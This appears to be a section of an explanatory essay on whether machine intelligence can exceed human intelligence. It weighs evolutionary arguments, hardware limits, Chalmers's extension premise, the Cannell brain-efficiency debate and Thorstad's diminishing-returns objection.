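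After less than a century of trying, researchers found a fairly simple learning method that works for many different abilities. This is some evidence against Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs are extraordinarily rare. The selection effect can't explain this success away, because people would have existed whether or not their attempts at AI succeeded. Like the evolution of echolocation, it is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the evolution of human intelligence, which our existence required.

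The evolutionary argument is unnecessary for mathematics and programming, which machines can already do at a high level. It remains useful for abilities that machines have yet to match, such as physical skill and learning from everyday experience. The biological evidence is also best for these abilities. An octopus can open a jar, a crow can make a tool it has never seen, and an elephant can remember for decades. Evolution produced such abilities in several separate lineages, so they probably did not require extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed. Language and advanced reasoning evolved only in people, as far as we know, and could have required much more luck, but machines have already made the most progress in these areas.

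## Whether evolution's lack of foresight leaves room above human intelligence

Natural selection never aimed at intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had produced the greatest intelligence possible. Many people who expect superintelligence rely on some version of this argument, which has five steps:

1. Natural selection favours a change only if the change helps an animal's genes to spread straight away.
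2. A lineage therefore tends to get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves, although a quite different design would be better.
3. Selection rewarded surviving offspring, and rewarded intelligence only when it led to more of them.
4. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal, run on whatever food our ancestors could find, and use slow neurons.
5. Human intelligence is therefore unlikely to be the greatest possible.

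Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, illustrate the second step with the appendix. It easily becomes infected, and before there were surgeons the infection could kill, so our ancestors would probably have done better without one. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't remove the organ by gradually shrinking it.

Changes that need several new parts at once have the same problem. Suppose a better kind of neuron required three new genes, each of which arose in one birth in 100,000 and did harm without the other two. All three would arise together in one birth in 10¹⁵. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the chance that any of them had all three is about one in 10,000. Yudkowsky points out that a human designer can plan several new parts together and add them all at once.

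### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that evolution wasn't guaranteed to produce the best possible design, but not how far short of the best people are. A process without foresight can still reach a limit. For example, evolution produced rod cells in the human eye that can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light there is, so no engineer can build a detector that responds to less.

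The argument also doesn't show that engineers could reach a better design if one exists. There might be minds far more intelligent than ours that nobody could find a way to build, just as there may be short proofs that no mathematician will ever think of. To argue that machines can do better because evolution didn't guarantee the best design, someone also has to explain what engineers can do that evolution could not.

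### Why people haven't already evolved to be more intelligent

Bostrom and Sandberg supply much of that explanation, though they were writing about improving people with drugs and genetic changes. They suggest asking of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They advise suspecting a hidden drawback if there is no answer. The three kinds of good answer they describe are that circumstances have changed, that evolution selected for something other than what we value, or that evolution could not produce the improvement.

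Some of the circumstances that limited the human brain have changed. The brain needs a lot of energy, especially early in life, and accounts for about 60% of a newborn's energy use. A bigger or busier brain would have left mother and child hungrier. A bigger one would also have made birth more dangerous, because walking upright limits the width of the birth canal. Babies could have done more of their growing after birth, but a longer childhood was very risky for hunter-gatherers. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have since reduced all of these problems.

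But a bigger brain might not help much. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) put the correlation between brain size and mental ability in people at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a person's. It matters more for AI that computers aren't limited by the width of a birth canal or the supply of food, so engineers can choose their size and power supply for other reasons.

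Mathematical ability illustrates the difference in goals. Someone might want to be better at mathematics for its beauty, or to get a better job, even if it meant having fewer children. Natural selection would have worked against that preference. Bostrom and colleagues add that there has been little selection for formal mathematics, as opposed to learning in general. They think fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve it, perhaps at the expense of smell or finding one's way by landmarks, a trade that would have been foolish for a hunter but might be reasonable for an accountant.

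Engineers can train a machine directly on mathematics, without also needing it to find a mate or escape predators. Their training goals, like evolution's pressures, don't match intelligence perfectly. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers may then train it to please customers. But developers can notice when this makes the model worse at reasoning and change the training, which natural selection could not do.

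Bostrom and Sandberg give silicon chips as an example of something evolution lacked the means to make. Living cells build with proteins, in water, using fairly weak chemical forces. They can't make a titanium skeleton and almost certainly couldn't make a fast silicon chip, however useful one would have been to an animal. Evolution is also limited by local optima, such as the appendix, and by lack of time.

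If a useful gene gives its carriers an advantage *s* in each generation, the ratio of carriers to everyone else grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each time. For small *s*, the gene takes about 9.2/*s* generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. With an advantage of 0.1%, that is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years each. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations. A gene that helped people to read would have needed an advantage of about 4% throughout that time to reach half the population, and until recently most people never learned to read.

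Bostrom and Sandberg warn against relying too heavily on the argument that evolution lacked the means, because evolution has often done with primitive materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones. A mosquito can fly, find food and reproduce on a tiny drop of sugar or blood. Their three answers explain why a better mind could exist without having evolved, but not how much better it could be.

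### What hardware allows

Physical comparisons give some idea of how much room there is. Yudkowsky describes the human mind as tuned to run on neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second. The table's figures for computers are rough but typical.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | about 200 times a second | billions of times a second |
| Signal speed | up to about 100 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
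| Size | about 1.4 kilograms | a warehouse or larger |
| Material in mind at once | about four unrelated items | about a million word fragments, in some language models |
| Copying a trained mind | impossible so far | minutes |

The fastest nerve signals need about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine 300 kilometres across could therefore send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

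The table doesn't show how many times better a machine could think. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second switches ten million times as fast as a neuron. But if a language model on that chip writes 100 words a second, it uses 20 million cycles for each word and is only about 40 times as fast as a person speaking. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at the same time.

Speed also isn't the same as intelligence in Chalmers's terms. A slow student given a thousand years might still never invent calculus. For some tasks, though, speed can replace insight. Chess programs became stronger than people largely by examining far more positions, and a scientist who could try a thousand ideas while her colleagues tried one would make discoveries they missed.

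A model can take in a long text without keeping track of everything in it. GPT-5 could take in hundreds of thousands of word fragments, yet it scored only four out of ten for working memory in the comparison of ten abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues. Still, LeCun blamed people's weakness at chess on too little working memory, and nobody has found a way to give a person more, whereas engineers can at least try different designs for machines.

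Copying may be the most important of these advantages, and it doesn't depend on how well a single mind thinks. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and when she retires, her hospital has to train somebody else from the beginning. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. Ten thousand copies could work on ten thousand problems, although they would all have the same blind spots.

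### From human level to something higher

Chalmers's extension premise says that if there is AI at the human level, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person. His argument for it relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
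3. Extending the method will produce AI more intelligent than any person.
4. Therefore, if there is AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person, unless something stops people from using their abilities.

Chalmers regards the second and third steps as following from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Machine learning seems to meet that definition. Once engineers have trained a system to the human level, they can look for a better learning algorithm, use a larger network or train for longer, and none of these improvements is specifically tied to human ability. He says the same of artificial evolution and of hand-written programs, since almost every program so far has had room for improvement.

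Brain emulation alone wouldn't produce intelligence above the human level, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original, but it might help people find a method that would. Researchers could run emulated scientists on faster hardware or in large groups. They could also alter an emulated brain and see what happened, which would be unethical to do to a living person.

Language models learn to imitate text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator would make human mistakes, as an emulation would. But no single person knows everything in that text, so a model that predicts all of it well has to learn more facts than anyone could. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward correct answers whether or not a person could have found them. Learning from results has no reason to level off near the best human performance, as learning by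 imitation alone might. For example, AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player.

The weak point in Chalmers's argument is the definition of "extendible". A method may be easy to improve up to some point and very hard to improve after that, though the word sounds all-or-nothing. Engineers improved the propeller aeroplane for forty years, but it never came close to breaking the sound barrier in level flight, which required jets and rockets. If machine learning reached the human level just as it was running out of useful data, the first step of the argument would hold only up to that level.

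It would be a coincidence if machine ability stopped at the human level, and so far it hasn't in the fields where machines have advanced most. Machines have solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. This supports the extension premise for mathematics, but it is weaker evidence for abilities where a computer can check few of the answers.

### The easy improvements may be gone

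Evolution has had a very long time to improve the nervous system, which is a good reason to doubt that any simple change would make it much better. If a slightly higher level of some brain chemical made people more intelligent without drawbacks, genes for producing more of it should already have spread. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but sleep has functions besides saving energy that biologists don't fully understand. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore expect a drug that reduced the need for sleep to have more troublesome side effects than one that only made people burn more calories.

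Yudkowsky respects evolution's designs despite its lack of foresight. He says that biologists have many theoretical reasons why a feature might be useless, but that "in practice the adaptationists usually win", meaning the people who think it does something. In his example, a designer might leave out the brain area for recognising faces when building an AI that had no use for faces. But evidence from brain injuries suggests that this area also helps people learn other very fine visual distinctions, so the designer could lose much more than she meant to.

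This is a strong argument against tinkering with brains, but a weaker one against building machines. Selection has acted on countless small variations in the brain, but never on a mind made of silicon that runs on mains electricity and learns from a whole library, so the absence of such minds in nature doesn't suggest that they would have a hidden flaw.

Selection has also had little time to work on general intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that human general intelligence is recent, so most of the brain's machinery evolved without it and has not had time to adapt to it. Selection has shaped the visual system for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning relies on parts that evolved for other jobs, and it would be surprising if they were also the best parts for reasoning.

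### Whether the brain is near a physical limit

In 2022, Jacob Cannell used physics to argue that the brain is close to the best practical computer possible for its size and low energy use. According to the summary in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he holds that no design could do substantially better on speed, energy use or memory access without doing worse on one of the others. On this account, neurons are slow because faster ones would use more energy and produce more heat, not because evolution failed to find anything better.

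Part of the argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argued that a useful computer must use much more energy than this, because it has to protect each bit from random noise and because its wires use energy over every nanometre a signal travels, as if a long line of tiny devices were each copying the bit to the next.

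A prize for checking this analysis drew over a hundred comments, and some of the most damaging were about its treatment of wires. Steven Byrnes, one of the three winners, pointed out that when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. Nothing in the wire copies a bit from one place to the next, so there is no reason to count energy for each supposed copy.

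Another participant, who used the name spxtr, tested the claim on an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal goes in at one end, 94 milliwatts come out at the other and the cable loses the remaining 906 milliwatts as heat. The number of bits the cable could carry each second is at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies it uses, *S* is the power of the signal that arrives and *N* is the power of the noise. With *B* at 5 billion cycles a second and only the noise that heat causes, *C* comes to about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by this rate, and then by the length of the cable, gives about 0.06 femtojoules for each bit and millimetre. Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times as much. As spxtr acknowledged, the wires inside a processor have to cope with more noise than an isolated cable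 does, but a limit that a real cable can beat isn't a law of physics.

DaemonicSigil, another of the winners, made the more general objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that moving information doesn't have to use up energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and in principle the energy used to launch it could be recovered when it stops. Cannell had estimated that one multiplication of the kind a synapse does would take about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital version at less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times lower.

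Cannell replied that he had meant the limits of *conventional* computers, which throw away the energy in each signal after using it. All ordinary chips and brains do this. Designs that recover the energy may never be practical, and very few people are working on them. This position is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker, because it is now a forecast about engineering that an inventor could prove wrong without breaking any law of thermodynamics. The organiser of the prize, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them during the debate but still thought that many of Cannell's points about trade-offs were sensible.

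Two physicists who spoke to the foundation Open Philanthropy also doubt that the brain is near the fundamental limits of efficiency. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its signals. He expects this to be far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near Landauer's limit, though he allows that biology may be very efficient in some cases.

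Evolution may have come closer to the limits of what neurons can do. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be at or near their physical limit. Thinner axons would allow more connections in the same space, but a single molecular channel opening by chance could set off a false signal in a very thin one. That is a reason to doubt that brains could evolve to be much more compact, but it doesn't apply to fibres made of glass or copper.

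Even if Cannell is right that no chip will ever do more with each watt than a brain does, machines could still exceed people, because they can use more power. A building that draws one megawatt uses as much power as about 60,000 brains. Like a crowd, it wouldn't automatically be more intelligent than one person, but 60,000 well-organised people can design an airliner, which no individual could. Cannell denies believing that AI can't go far beyond people. He expects mostly smooth but transformative progress, leading to a singularity in about 2048. He was arguing against Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI could suddenly become vastly more efficient by rewriting its own program.

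### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Chalmers doubts that people are near a ceiling for some other reason. He says the laws of physics probably limit intelligence somewhere, but it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to that limit. He also sees little reason to think that the limit on the intelligence people can create is exactly their own level.

He also doubts that human intelligence is a local peak, where every small change would make it worse. One of his reasons is that there are so many ways to change a mind that at least one is probably an improvement. If 100 independent changes each had an even chance of being an improvement, the chance that none of them was would be about one in 10³⁰. But this calculation would be fair only for a mind chosen at random. Natural selection has already made many of the available improvements, so those that remain may be rare.

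His other reason is better. Designers don't have to climb in small steps, because they can see a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". Engineers did not arrive at the jet engine through a series of slightly better propellers. An engineer who begins with silicon and a learning algorithm also isn't starting from the human peak, so whether small changes could improve human intelligence matters less to her than whether her own approach can surpass it.

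In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they could then improve very quickly for very long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in enough extra money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

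Thorstad adds that a single slow component can hold back a whole system. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but not to expect it to stop at the human level. Chess programs improved along such a straight line and still passed the world champion. Whether progress looks like a straight line also depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means that a player should score about ten times as many points as her opponent, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred times as many, so a steady rise in rating multiplies her advantage. Chalmers likewise argues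 that the growth of intelligence in general looks explosive on some scales and steady on others.

Diminishing returns can lead to very different outcomes even when they start the same way. If each generation's gain is half the one before, starting at 10%, the total gain levels off at about 21%. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the tenth generation gaining a tenth as much as the first, the total has no upper limit, but ability takes about 620 generations to double. The two cases are identical for the first two generations. Knowing that improvements are shrinking is therefore not enough to tell whether ability will level off.

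Thorstad's argument is strongest against a machine that becomes hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people in a short time. A machine has to improve far less than that to exceed the most capable person. The difference in ability between an average adult and someone like Turing is large enough to transform science, yet it arises from small differences between brains of nearly the same design. It would be odd if a further improvement of similar size were impossible.

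### Different amounts of room for different abilities

People who regard intelligence as a bundle of faculties can conclude that there is room above human intelligence without assuming that it has a single scale or ceiling. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that evolution made people specialists in the skills they needed to survive, and expect machines to surpass people at one task after another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect machines to outdo people in many areas.

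On this view, the room to exceed human performance should vary by ability. There is none at noughts and crosses, because a careful child can already play perfectly. There should be most in abilities that selection had the least time or reason to improve. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. They explain it by what mattered for survival, since our ancestors had to move around without falling over for a very long time but did not have to play chess.

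But the paradox concerns how hard it is for engineers to match human abilities, and an ability that is hard to match can still be far from the best possible. Hawks see more sharply than people, dogs have a far better sense of smell, and bats find their way by echoes. These animals show that human perception is not the best possible, even after hundreds of millions of years of selection. No animal reasons better than people do, so evidence that human reasoning can be exceeded has to come from machines, and in mathematics it now has. No animal offers a comparison for the judgement needed to end a war or bring up a child either, and there is no agreed way to score a machine on it.
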